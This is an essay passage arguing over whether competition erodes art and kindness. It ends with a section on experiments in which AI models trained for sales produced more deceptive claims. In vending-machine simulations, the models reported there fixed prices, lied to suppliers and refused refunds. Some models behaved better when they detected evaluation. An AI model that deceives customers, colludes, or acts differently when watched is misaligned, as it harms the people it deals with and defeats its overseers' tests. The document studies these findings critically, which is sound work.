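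In the second scenario, the workers stay conscious but do nothing except work. People enjoy jokes, dancing, friendship and art because such tastes helped their ancestors survive and have children. In other conditions, the most successful workers might be those who work without a break to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". Compassion could also disappear wherever helping others put the helper at a net disadvantage.

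Lovers of art might run out of resources and die out, or they might carry on as before while their share of the world's wealth shrank towards nothing. Bostrom counts both outcomes as disasters, because their expanding competitors would use up matter and energy that could have supported better lives. Someone who only wants music to survive somewhere might be content with the second outcome.

### How much a small gap matters

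Suppose two societies start with the same output. Each invests 30% of its output and grows by 3% a year, and the growth rate is proportional to the share invested. One of them then moves 1% of its output from investment to music, so it invests 29% and grows by 2.9% a year. After *t* years, the faster-growing society's output is (1.03/1.029)^*t* times the other's.

| Years | Faster society's output relative to the musical one's | Musical society's share of their combined output |
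|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.1 | 48% |
| 1,000 | 2.6 | 27% |
| 10,000 | About 16,500 | 0.006% |

The musical society never shrinks. After a century it produces 17 times as much as it did at the start, and few of its members would notice that it was falling behind its competition.

Growth would hit physical limits long before the ten thousand years in the last row had passed, so that row is not a forecast. At 2.9% a year, output would multiply by about 10^124 over that period, and the observable universe contains only around 10^80 atoms. The musical society therefore has less time to fall behind than in the table. But selection can continue after total output stops rising, if the faster society can take the slower one's land or energy.

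Small differences in growth rates have had large effects before. The economist Hanson estimates in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that the human population doubled about every 250,000 years before farming and about every thousand years after it began. Farming populations therefore grew by only about 0.07% a year. Over ten thousand years, that rate produces a thousandfold increase, while foragers growing at the old rate would have increased by 3%.

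Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* also uses farming as its main historical example. Early farmers were worse nourished and had more disease than foragers, but they got more food from each piece of land, which supported more people. Their numbers let them win fights over territory, and foragers had to move, die or take up farming. Assadi thinks most people would have rejected this change if they had been able to choose. But farmers carved statues and composed epics, so thousands of years of competition made life harder without eliminating art.

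### Why prosperity might be temporary

People today can afford art and leisure because output has grown faster than population. Bostrom regards this as an evolutionary disequilibrium. Human tastes evolved in conditions that no longer exist, and they don't lead people to have as many descendants as they could. A man whose only aim was to have many children would spend his time donating to sperm banks. Most couples in rich countries have far fewer children than they could support.

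If tastes for large families pass from parents to children, those tastes should spread. Bostrom's example is the Hutterites, a Christian sect that opposes birth control and whose women had nine children each on average. But many children of strict sects leave, and children take years to grow up, both of which slow the spread.

The population of uploads could double within days, far faster than any economy has grown. If average income started at 64 times the level needed to survive, and the population doubled every week while output barely changed, average income would fall to subsistence in six weeks. Settling space would not prevent this. Bostrom notes that even a civilisation expanding at the speed of light would gain resources roughly in proportion to the square of time, while an unrestrained population grows exponentially. At subsistence, an upload that spent anything on concerts would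 have less to spend on copying itself.

### Art as display

Competition might preserve art if art helps people compete. A peacock's tail is a burden that only a healthy bird can carry, so peahens have evolved to prefer it. Poems, parties and fine clothes may similarly show intelligence or wealth in ways that are hard to fake. Minds in the far future would still need to show their worth to rivals and partners, and some might do so through art.

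Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that competition would preserve worthwhile forms of display. First, much of the display in nature serves to attract mates, and uploaded minds would reproduce by copying themselves. Second, ways of proving one's qualities that use fewer resources may replace display. Lenders already rely on bank statements more than on an expensive watch, and a future auditor might inspect a mind directly. Third, extravagant display need not be worth having. At potlatch ceremonies in the American Northwest, for example, Kwakiutl chiefs competed by publicly destroying great quantities of their own wealth.

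The history of ornament somewhat supports these doubts. If Scott Alexander's status theory is right, rich people kept displaying their status after they gave up ornament, but their displays benefited passers-by less.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel is more hopeful. In *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025), he agrees that reproductive competition would probably return even in a world with very advanced technology, because a single lineage that multiplies exponentially is enough to restart it. But he points out that evolution often favours cooperation, and that mates might prefer great artistic taste or benevolence. Competing minds might also work together on vast, beautiful projects. His suggestion about mates depends on sexual reproduction, which Bostrom's uploads lack. Cooperation is a firmer reason for hope, since it can be an advantage however minds reproduce,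 but it extends only to those who have something to offer in return, so the hens on the egg farm would gain nothing from it.

### Scott Alexander's fish farms

Scott Alexander's 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch* popularized similar fears. Moloch, the god to whom parents sacrificed children, stands for situations in which competitors give up what they love in order to win and end up no further ahead.

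One of his examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms, each of which would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. Each farm's waste lowers every farm's profit by $1 a month, so nobody earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month. If all the farmers install one, each earns $700. But a farmer who then switches his off earns $999 and leaves the others with $699. The others have the same incentive, and if they all switch off their filters, they earn nothing again.

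Scott Alexander argues that when competitors can gain an edge by sacrificing something they value, those who do so prosper and the rest disappear. Eventually everyone has made the sacrifice and nobody has the edge. He sees this process in capitalism, arms races and the rise of farming. He thinks four things currently limit the damage. Many people have resources to spare. Bodies have limits, so a slave worked to exhaustion produces less. Firms and politicians have to please customers and voters. Governments and social codes also help people coordinate. He expects technology to weaken all four.

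Pleasing customers, for example, protects only what customers can see. Coffee growers might find a pesticide that raises their yields but sickens drinkers, and neither drinkers nor regulators would know about it at first. The egg farm has the same problem. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the coffee example in *Moloch Hasn't Won*, calls such assessments of the world quite gloomy.

In *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, the blogger Nintil objects that the essay treats people as completely selfish, and that its problems become much easier if they are only 95% selfish. But in the fish farm example, a 95% selfish farmer would still switch off his filter, if "95% selfish" means that he values a dollar for somebody else at five cents. Switching it off gains him $299 and costs the other 999 farmers $1 each, which he counts as about $50. He would have to value a dollar for somebody else at about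 30 cents before he left the filter running.

Nintil argues more convincingly that real competitors usually meet again. If all the farmers would abandon their filters the month after anyone cheated, a cheat would gain $299 once and then lose $700 every month. That threat works best in small groups where people can watch one another. On a lake with a thousand farms, one cheat costs each neighbour a dollar, and they may not notice.

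Market competition is also less severe than the essay assumes. Firms have to attract workers as well as customers, and some workers will accept lower pay for an easier job. Rivals sometimes merge instead of competing until one fails, as the payment companies PayPal and X.com did in 2000. Nintil cites evidence that countries have not generally competed to weaken their pollution rules. People can also foresee a disaster and act, which evolution can't do.

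These points are strong evidence against the view that present-day capitalism destroys values, but they are weaker evidence about what happens over ten thousand years. Cooperation that benefits those who cooperate will survive competition, but selection would remove generosity that slightly disadvantages givers and never benefits them in return. The 5% of unselfishness might therefore not last.

Nintil also complains that Scott Alexander mixes different problems. The fish farmers all want clean water, so an enforced agreement would make them all better off. Bostrom's tireless workers may not want to stop, and art lovers would have nothing to offer them in exchange for slowing down. The farmers can therefore solve their problem by coordinating with everyone's consent, but slowing the workers may require force.

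### Foragers, farmers and the frontier

Hanson has a theory of why people have become gentler as they have grown richer, and why this might not last. In blog posts collected in *Our Past*, he contrasts the values of foragers and farmers. By his account, foragers spent more time on music, dance and storytelling, shared more, and disliked domination. Farming required people to work long hours at dull tasks, obey superiors and prepare for war. Religion, honour and shame pushed them to do this, reinforced by fear of hunger and death. Industry then made people rich and safe enough to return to ways of living that feel more natural.

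If this is right, getting richer should bring more art, less cruelty to people and animals, and more respect for nature, at least for a while. Benjamin Friedman also links prosperity to tolerance, but he attributes tolerance to rising incomes, while Hanson attributes it to wealth and safety. On Hanson's view, a rich country that stopped growing could stay gentle as long as its people felt secure. His evidence is mostly broad patterns from surveys and anthropology rather than direct tests, and two types of society are too few to describe ten thousand years of farming cultures.

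Hanson does not expect forager values to win in the long run if societies keep competing. Farming showed that culture can make people do unnatural things when those things are advantageous, and later societies could reuse farming's methods. Religious emulated people, for example, might accept deletion when more efficient versions of themselves became available.

In *On Evolved Values*, a 2021 post, Hanson predicts that our distant descendants will consciously value having more descendants above all. He argues that evolution gave people a jumble of desires, such as those for sex and status, because these led to descendants in past environments. When environments change, wanting descendants directly and working out how to have them would be more reliable. He thinks a government could not easily prevent this shift, because if it controlled who could reproduce, selection would favour the people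 best at winning its approval.

Hanson's essay on the frontier imagines settlers spreading through space a million years from now. They send out seeds, each somewhere between a grain of pollen and a battleship in size. A seed lands near a star or other rich source of materials, builds an economy there and launches more seeds. Hanson assumes that technology has stopped improving and that no authority can control the frontier. The fastest settlers reach the next star first, so after many generations the settlers in the lead all behave in nearly the same way. They spend almost nothing on luxuries and don't care what state they leave a place in. Hanson estimates at least a 5% chance that his assumptions will fit at least 5% of humanity's descendants.

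The outlook is better behind the frontier. A few settlers who give up the race and stay behind can develop the places that others have stripped and abandoned. Leaving them there takes only a tiny share of resources, so selection against it is weak. Hanson also assumes that sending seeds takes so many resources that conquering a settled place would use more than it gained. The settlers could therefore keep whatever way of life they happened to have, including an artistic one. He thinks that even people at the frontier could find value, nobility and happiness in their hard lives.

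### Compete first, create later

The most direct reply to the selection argument is that people who love art can compete just as hard as people who don't, and make art afterwards. Assadi traces this idea to Carl Shulman, who proposed it in 2012, and Paul Christiano, who developed it in 2013.

Shulman compared two civilisations that start settling space at about the same time. One wants to fill the universe with people leading rich and happy lives, and the other wants only to expand. The first can send out probes that travel almost as fast as possible, with instructions to start creating good lives only once they have reached the most distant galaxies within range. These instructions might add a billionth to the vast store of technical knowledge that a probe needs anyway, and might slow the probe by a trillionth. Over ten billion light-years, the first civilisation's probes would fall a hundredth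 of a light-year behind those of the pure expanders, which would matter far less than chance collisions on the way.

The race between civilisations has an end, because the universe is expanding and moving distant galaxies out of reach, leaving only those within a few billion light-years accessible. A growth disadvantage of a trillionth a year would be fatal only if the race went on for ever. After ten billion years of compounding, the slower civilisation would still have 99% as much as its rival, a very different outcome from the musical society's.

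Christiano made the more general point that selection need not favour selfishness. Anyone who cares about the distant future, whether they want happy people or copies of themselves, has reason to survive, gather resources and resist attack. Selection does favour patience, because an investor who spends less now ends up with more, whatever the money is for. In the growth table, the faster society might be saving for music too. After a thousand years it could afford 2.6 times as many orchestras as the musical society had.

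Christiano argues that selection has not worked this way in the past because animals don't plan for distant goals and humans can't reliably pass on their values. Among animals, only those with a direct urge to eat and breed left many descendants. Humans can plan, but their children often disagree with them, and a charitable foundation has to hire staff from the general population, so the staff's values gradually replace the founder's. If people could create successors that shared their aims, and machines might share them, those with the most influence in a thousand years would be the successors of people who care today about what happens then.

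Christiano expected these patient values to be fairly altruistic, since most people's selfish wishes concern their own near future. This is a guess, and a patient dictator might want to fill a galaxy with monuments to himself. But Christiano also thought that people deliberately trying to do good would create most of the value in the world even if they controlled only 1% of its resources.

### What waiting requires

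Hanson replied to Shulman that the plan would take great foresight and self-control. Its followers would have to compete as fiercely as anyone for billions of years and then recognise when to stop. Shulman answered that it is easier to program self-control into a probe than to find a human with that much patience. Shulman seems right about the probes, but the people who launch them also have to agree on what to create, and they have to pay for something they will never see.

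Accurate copying is another requirement. Computers can compare several copies of their instructions and correct differences, so random errors could be extremely rare. Bostrom makes the same point about uploads, but adds that minds also change by learning, improving themselves and combining with others, and that nobody may be able to predict the results. Even a few defectors could eventually outgrow the rest. Suppose one colony in a million abandons art and grows by 3% a year while the others grow by 2.9%. If they could sustain those rates, the defectors would match all the others combined after about 14,000 years. Shulman's colonies are less exposed because they give up almost no speed, so a defector would gain little. Accurate copying would also help programs whose only goal was expansion. Human children often reject their parents' obsessions, which slows selection, but such a program would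 pass that goal on intact.

Defence could take far more resources than carrying instructions. Suppose a rival uses 100 units of resources to attack a settlement that also has 100 units. If the settlement needs only 10 to hold the rival off, it can use the other 90 to create good lives. If defence takes as much as attack, the settlement has nothing left. Hanson assumes that defending against invaders takes few resources, but he allows that weapons able to destroy a settlement from a distance might be within an attacker's means. A rival with no interest in the settlement's resources might be willing to use such weapons.

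Such a rival could also burn whole star systems to travel slightly faster. Shulman's civilisation would copy this early on, when a little extra speed wins many galaxies, and stop as fewer galaxies remained. If burning star systems gave a large advantage throughout the race, the civilisation would have to either lose or destroy the star systems it was racing to claim.

The plan works least well for things people want to enjoy now. A generation that gives up its Sunday walks so that its distant descendants can walk still loses its own. Christiano's argument also implies that people who insist on present enjoyment will lose influence. Competition therefore threatens the leisure of competitors more than it threatens art in the distant future.

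Compassion is harder still to postpone. If the fastest way to expand uses conscious workers who suffer, a compassionate civilisation can't expand as fast without causing the suffering it wants to prevent. It might also refuse to lie or break treaties while its rivals do both. How much this would disadvantage it depends on whether cruelty and deceit help. They often fail when the same parties keep dealing with each other, but someone with nothing to trade has less protection against them.

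### Three ways to escape

Bostrom considered leaving the survival of conscious, art-loving minds to markets, since people who want them to survive could pay for them. But he thought each person would leave others to pay, as the neighbours do with the façade. This approach also requires somebody to enforce property rights against rivals who might become very powerful, and the art lovers' values to last for generations.

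Bostrom proposed changing the rules of competition. A government could tax minds that outsource their functions and subsidise those that stay whole, so that living well would no longer be a competitive disadvantage. But a single country that did this would fall behind others that didn't, and might give up the policy even before anyone conquered it. Mill had made an exception for national defence for a similar reason. Bostrom concluded that if the default course is bleak, only a singleton could change it. A singleton is a world order with one decision-making power at the top, such as a world government, a stable alliance or even a shared moral code that enforced itself. It would need to control only those competitors that threatened to crowd out worthwhile lives.

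Assadi defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. He names three things that could prevent it: a world government, strong cooperation between independent powers, or a strong advantage for defenders.

No government has ever ruled the whole world, and one that lasted a million years would still cover only a small part of the time available. A world government might also be terrible. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan's warning that a global totalitarian state could stagnate without falling behind, because it would have no rivals. Bostrom also acknowledges the risk of permanent oppression. In *On Evolved Values*, Hanson accepts that a strong government could in principle halt evolution, but he expects the resulting civilisation to rot and does not think the benefits would justify the harm.

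Cooperation without a ruler has worked on a small scale. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved one spot along each day. They monitored one another without an outside authority, but they could see who was in the wrong spot. Rival states would find it harder to detect each other's secret weapons. Assadi thinks that reliable lie detectors, or machines that rivals build together to enforce a treaty, might help. But in one programming contest, entrants wrote honest-looking software to rig a fictional nuclear inspection. The winner's program could pass off an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead.

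A strong defence would let people ignore their competitors without needing anyone's agreement. Foragers on the Andaman Islands kept their way of life partly because farmers could not reach them. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will move groups of galaxies too far apart to affect one another. Until then, Assadi notes, people might have to consume less now to reach a safe position, as they would under Shulman's plan.

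Assadi uses these conditions to set a minimum probability. Suppose someone thinks there is a 70% chance that no lasting world government will form, a 60% chance that cooperation will then fail too, and a 50% chance that defence will then be too weak. Multiplying these gives 21%. To get below 1% with equal confidence in each escape, a person would have to be more than 78% sure that each would work, given that the earlier ones had failed. The calculation leaves out extinction and assumes that competition is bound to take over if all three fail. Competition can be slow to do so. Countries keep many costly habits, such as restricting nuclear power more tightly than fossil fuels, and Assadi suggests that technology changes too fast for selection to remove them. If progress stopped, selection would have time to remove them.

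## Experiments with AI systems told to win sales or profit

Competition may take centuries to change a society, but researchers can spend an hour or two training an AI model to please customers and then check whether it has become less honest. They can also put a model in charge of a simulated business and read the reasoning it writes before each decision.

### Training models to please an audience

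In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, to compete for customers, votes and attention. Language models are the systems that write text for chatbots such as ChatGPT. The paper is named after the god in Scott Alexander's essay.

In the sales task, a model read the description of a product sold on Amazon and wrote two pitches for it. Twenty simulated customers each commented on the pitches and chose one. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played all the customers, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. El and Zou then trained the model only on the pitch that most customers chose. In a second version, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments. In the other two tasks, models wrote campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news articles. El and Zou instructed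 the models to stay faithful to the source in all three tasks.

Each trained model then wrote text about 1,024 new products, candidates or articles. Simulated audiences chose between its text and the untrained model's. GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, checked both texts for misconduct.

El and Zou summarize their results as 6.3% more sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, 4.9% more vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, and 7.5% more engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The first number in each pair is the trained model's lead over an even split, in percentage points, so 6.3% more sales means that customers chose its pitch about 56 times in 100. The second number is a relative increase, usually from a low starting point.

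The first two pairs also combine results from different training runs. The 6.3% came from a version of Llama whose deceptive marketing rose by only 5.7%, and the 22.3% came from a version of Qwen whose vote share rose by only 2.4 points. The table below pairs each gain with the same model's conduct, using only results from training with text feedback.

| Model and task | Lead over an even split | Misconduct counted | Before training | After training |
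|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, sales | 5.9 points | Misrepresenting the product | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, sales | 0.5 points | Misrepresenting the product | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Llama, elections | 4.9 points | Adding figures not in the source | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Qwen, elections | 3.0 points | Adding figures not in the source | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Llama, social media | 2.4 points | Adding figures not in the source | 7.78% | 5.53% |
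| Qwen, social media | 7.5 points | Adding figures not in the source | 1.66% | 4.79% |

Out of 1,024 sales pitches, Llama misrepresented the product in about 23 before training and 27 afterwards. This difference means little, because when GPT-4o judged the untrained model three times, the count ranged from 18 to 26. Qwen's inaccurate social media posts rose from 17 to 49, which is too large an increase to be due to chance. But Llama's posts became more accurate as they became more popular.

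The test for disinformation was crude. GPT-4o counted as disinformation any figure that was not in the source, so it would have missed a false claim that contained no numbers. One trained model wrote that a bombing in the Pakistani city of Quetta had killed 80 people, when the article said at least 78. In the sales task, a model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description named no material.

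El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by traits such as age, education and income. The trained models again had higher win rates, and their conduct was often but not always worse. Misrepresentation rose by 18% on average and populist phrases by 19%, but invented figures in campaign statements did not increase on average, and encouragement of dangerous behaviour fell slightly.

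In a survey, 38 real people also preferred the trained Llama's pitches, choosing them over the untrained model's in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. Misleading claims can explain very little of the training's success. Training added them to about 0.3% of pitches, so even if every such pitch had turned a loss into a win, they would account for only 0.3 of the 5.9 points Llama gained with simulated customers. GPT-4o missed some misleading pitches, but it would have had to miss nearly all of them to change this conclusion. A seller who removed the misleading claims could probably have kept most of the extra sales.

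The experiment has no comparison group of models trained on randomly chosen pitches, so some of the change may come from the extra training rather than the audience's approval. If approval caused the change, the process is closer to the selection argument than to Huber and colleagues' short contests between people. Nobody told the models to lie, but losing pitches dropped out of the training data, and the simulated customers had no way to catch a false claim. El and Zou note that real customers know more and can punish made-up claims. For example, someone who bought the "silicone" case could return it.

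### A year in charge of a vending machine

Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI models run businesses, puts already trained models in charge of a simulated vending machine. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) introduced the first version of this test to see whether models could stay coherent through a long job. The best models made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that went wrong, for example because it forgot orders it had placed.

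Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, in which a model starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for a site in San Francisco. It looks for suppliers online, bargains with them by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Some suppliers try to cheat it, others go out of business, and unhappy customers ask for refunds. The score is the model's bank balance after a simulated year, averaged over five or six runs.

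Vending-Bench Arena is a separate contest in which several models run vending machines at the same location. They can trade, undercut each other or agree on prices, but each has its own score. Press reports sometimes confuse the Arena with the solo test. For example, TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) attributes Claude Opus 5's record average of $11,182 to "competitive vending machine operation", but that average comes from solo runs.

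The following table gives solo scores for models from Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and xAI (Grok). Its descriptions of the models' conduct draw on both kinds of test and on Andon Labs' reading of the models' reasoning and emails.

| Model | Average solo balance | Conduct that Andon Labs reported |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Joined price cartels and lied about paying refunds |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Joined price cartels and deceived others |
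| Claude Opus 4.8 | Well below Opus 4.7 | Fixed prices less often, with no other deception found |
| Claude Fable 5 | Below Opus 4.7 | Started price cartels and lied to a supplier |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined cartels in all six arena games |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Refused to collude, but lied to suppliers and refused refunds |
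| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, and hid duplicate shipments |

Opus 4.6 was the first of these systems to attract attention for its conduct. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reported that it avoided refunds and coordinated prices with competitors. BusinessDay reported that it earned more than twice as much as GPT-5.2, which made $3,591.

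Opus 5's record was only $245 above Opus 4.7's result, and Andon Labs estimated the uncertainty in Opus 5's average at about $2,100. GPT-6 Astra has since beaten that record by 39%.

### Did honesty cost money?

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes Opus 4.8 as better behaved than its predecessor but much worse at making money. This is not clear evidence that decency reduces profit, because much of the shortfall had nothing to do with scruples. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much cash to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in one run. It often left its vending machine mostly empty. It also rewrote the same strategy document about a hundred times per run, and did better when Andon Labs limited how much it reasoned.

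Honesty is more likely to have reduced Opus 4.8's profit in bargaining. Opus 4.7 got suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted, and bluffing can help a buyer do that. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a bluff that worked. Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for each soda, and its supplier had refused to give it a discount. Opus 5.5 then told another supplier that it was paying $1.00, and that supplier matched the price.

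Andon Labs counted a false figure as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it when it wrote the false one, or if the model's reasoning showed that it had invented the number on purpose. By that standard GPT-6 Astra never lied, yet it made more money than any model that did. A model can get low prices without lying, by bargaining persistently or finding better suppliers.

Comparing models from different companies cannot show whether lying increases profit, because the models differ in skill as well as honesty. Lying may have helped Opus 5.5 make more money, and GPT-6 Astra might have made even more than it did if it had lied too. A better test would have the same model run the same business twice, once with an instruction to deal honestly and once without.

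Opus 5.5 considered and rejected price-fixing about thirty times in the arena. Those refusals cannot explain why it earned less than Opus 5 when each ran a machine alone, because a model playing alone has no competitors to collude with.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) includes the clearest comparison of how readily two models collude. In a different set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, and Opus 4.8 did so in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, a gap this wide would occur by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other models, which gave it more opportunities to collude, but a larger share of its emails were about coordinating prices.

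In its arena games, Fable 5 was the only model to propose a cartel, and it finished behind both Opus 4.8, which accepted such offers, and GPT-5.5, which never accepted them. Whoever starts a cartel depends on the others to keep their prices up, and customers in the arena nearly always buy whatever is cheapest.

Competition was probably good for those customers. In four arena games between the newest models Andon Labs tested in September 2026, GPT-6 Sol averaged $10,530, Opus 5.5 $8,094 and Grok 4.7 $7,930. Each made less than it had alone, and none colluded. Competition at a shared site tends to push prices down, which helps buyers, but it also gives sellers a reason to collude to keep prices high.

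### Orders, penalties and imaginary customers

The instructions in Vending-Bench 2 make profit the model's "primary goal" and state that only the final bank balance counts. In the reports on Opus 4.6, the wording was "whatever it takes". This is the situation in Holmstrom and Milgrom's economic model, where an employer who pays only for what is easy to measure gets less of everything else. An AI model that lies under these orders may be following them too literally, and might behave differently if also asked to be honest. But asking doesn't guarantee honesty, since El and Zou's models sometimes invented facts after being told to stay faithful to the source.

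A lie in the simulation has no consequences unless a supplier, customer or competitor reacts to it. A real firm could face a lawsuit, a fine or the loss of its best supplier. Such penalties might have a large effect on some models. When Opus 4.8 turned down a price-fixing deal, it wrote that colluding was "risky and probably against the rules". The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that "ethics and integrity matter more than short-term gains from collusion". Both refused, but a model that is honest only out of caution, like the merchant who protects his reputation, may stop being honest when nobody is checking.

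Models also often work out that the business is not real. Fable 5 wrote that it could skip a payment because customers were "part of the simulation anyway". Deceiving an imaginary supplier hurts nobody, so this conduct may be weak evidence of how the model would treat a real one. But believing the business was simulated does not explain everything Fable 5 did. It called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" and later proposed it in the same run. It also refused to commit insurance fraud when Andon Labs tried to get it to, though the insurer was also imaginary. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoided what was easy to detect more than what was harmful.

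Suspicion can also lower earnings. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report on Andon Labs' findings, describes how Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the vending-machine test and recalled details of the paper about it. It thought a supplier going out of business was a trap, and it treated customers' complaints as exam questions. It was partly right, since the test's designers do include suppliers who cheat or fail. But it placed only small orders, which didn't qualify for wholesale prices, and it ranked twelfth.

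Models might also behave better than usual when there are signs that they are being graded. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task designed to elicit cheating. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions began by stating that the task measured behaviour. With the same statement, the earlier Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls these quick experiments very tentative.

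Developers have published little about the size or direction of this effect. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for Opus 5. Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the model would have acted without that awareness. Bad conduct in a simulated shop could therefore overstate the danger in a real one, and good conduct could understate it.

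Real businesses would make better tests. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models invent companies and compete to make the most profit from real customers. The companies on display have lost money so far. Same Day Funeral Programs, for example, made two sales and lost $503. With so few customers, these companies provide little evidence about how a profit-seeking model treats the people who pay it.

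### Does pleasing people make AI output less varied?

None of these experiments tested beauty. El and Zou did not measure whether the winning pitches were better written or more alike, and an AI managing a vending machine has little reason to make anything attractive. Other studies have examined the variety of AI-made text and images, but they mostly reward models for pleasing raters rather than for making sales.

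Developers often train a language model by asking people to compare pairs of its answers and rewarding the kind they prefer. In 2023 Robert Kirk and colleagues found that this made a model's answers much less varied than training it on examples did. *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), by Jiayi Zhang and colleagues, attributes part of the loss to the raters, who tend to favour text that sounds familiar. Training can turn even a slight preference for the more familiar of two equally good poems into a strong habit. Zhang and colleagues recovered much of the variety by asking a model for several answers and the probability of each. Its creative writing became roughly 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied, so the training had not erased its ability to write less familiar poems.

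Models from different companies also produce similar work. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models 50 times each for a metaphor about time. Most answers compared time to a river or a weaver. Training models to please raters may have contributed to this, but the models also learned from much of the same text.

Experiments with images provide more direct evidence. In *Flow-GRPO* (2025), Jie Liu and colleagues trained an image generator to score well with a program that predicts which pictures people will prefer. Its pictures drifted towards a single style. When they added a penalty for moving too far from the original generator, it could still improve its score while losing less variety. A company could therefore get pictures that are both popular and varied, but only if it valued variety enough to include the penalty.

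Quality can rise while variety falls. In an experiment published in 2024 by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, people wrote very short stories, some with ideas from a language model. Readers judged the AI-assisted stories more creative on average, but those stories were also more similar to one another, so individual writers benefited from the model while readers as a group got a narrower range of stories.

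This evidence is too limited to show that markets will make AI art dull. It covers music even less well than text and images, and none of these studies rewarded a model according to sales or streams. Buyers might favor novelty more than raters do, because someone who has bought one song about a river may want the next to be about something else.

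## Does the case against growth support fears about advanced AI?

The models that lied to imaginary suppliers were running vending machines, whereas fears about advanced AI concern systems that could run companies, governments or armies. This might happen after a singularity, a period in which AI improves itself or the economy so fast that change becomes radical and hard to predict. Some critics of growth think these fears follow from their case. They argue that if a society already gives too little weight to beauty and kindness, its machines will probably give them even less.

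The case against growth supports some fears about advanced AI more clearly than others. Suppose a town loves its valley and AI destroys it anyway. A hospital might ask a very capable system to find cures, and the system might cover the valley with computers because nothing in its aims refers to the valley or the people who walk there. A company whose owners care only about expansion might order an obedient system to build a warehouse there. Or ten companies with obedient systems, all owned by people who love the valley, might each try to build on it because they expect a rival to do so if they don't. The hospital's AI is indifferent to the valley and the ten companies are driven by competition, so only the warehouse clearly depends on somebody caring too much about growth.

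### A devil in their own image

*Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017), an essay for BuzzFeed News by the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, argues that fears of runaway AI are really about capitalism. Chiang took an example from the entrepreneur Elon Musk, who had imagined an AI that picks strawberries, keeps improving itself and destroys civilisation to turn the Earth's surface into strawberry fields. Chiang replied that technology companies already behave like this, because they try to grow exponentially and crush their competitors, whatever the consequences.

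Chiang argued that the strawberry picker lacks insight, the ability to step back and ask whether it is doing the right thing. He thought corporations lack it too, because capitalism pushes their managers to let the market decide what is good. He concluded that Silicon Valley had created "a devil in their own image". He thought the fears were probably sincere but need not reflect a real threat, and he worried more about the market power of Google, Facebook and Amazon.

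Replying in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), Scott Alexander agreed that companies and future AI systems might both pursue a simple goal and ignore most of what people value. Facebook's staff know that people enjoy offline friendships, for example, but the company has little incentive to act on this. He objected to treating this similarity as a reason to dismiss the danger from AI. Fusion power plants would resemble stars, but nobody concludes from this that engineers will never build one.

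The psychiatrist Scott Alexander was also wary of explaining a worry as projection, because a patient who says that her husband hates their children may be right. He added that the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the worry about AI, and scientists such as Stephen Hawking endorsed it, before Silicon Valley's billionaires took it up. A chronology by the ecologist Salvador Pueyo goes back further, to a writer who warned in 1863 that people might become to machines what horses and dogs are to people. Chiang could answer that 1863 was already an age of industrial capitalism.

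The origin of a fear doesn't determine whether it is true. A shopkeeper who cheats his customers may suspect his suppliers of cheating him because he assumes they are like him. He could still be right, and he can find out by weighing the deliveries. A person's motives matter when they ask others to take their word for something, but much less when others can check the argument or run the experiment.

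Several readers of Scott Alexander's post defended Chiang by saying that he was writing about capitalism and used AI only as a way to discuss it. On that reading, the essay could be right about companies without bearing on whether AI is dangerous. But Chiang did make one direct argument about AI. He wrote that the idea of superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, is so vague that it could take almost any form, such as a mathematician that only proves theorems. One reader answered that if it could take almost any form, there is little reason to assume that most forms would be safe. Another pointed out that even a system whose only goal was to prove theorems could prove more of them by turning people into computers.

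### An AI that nobody told to grow

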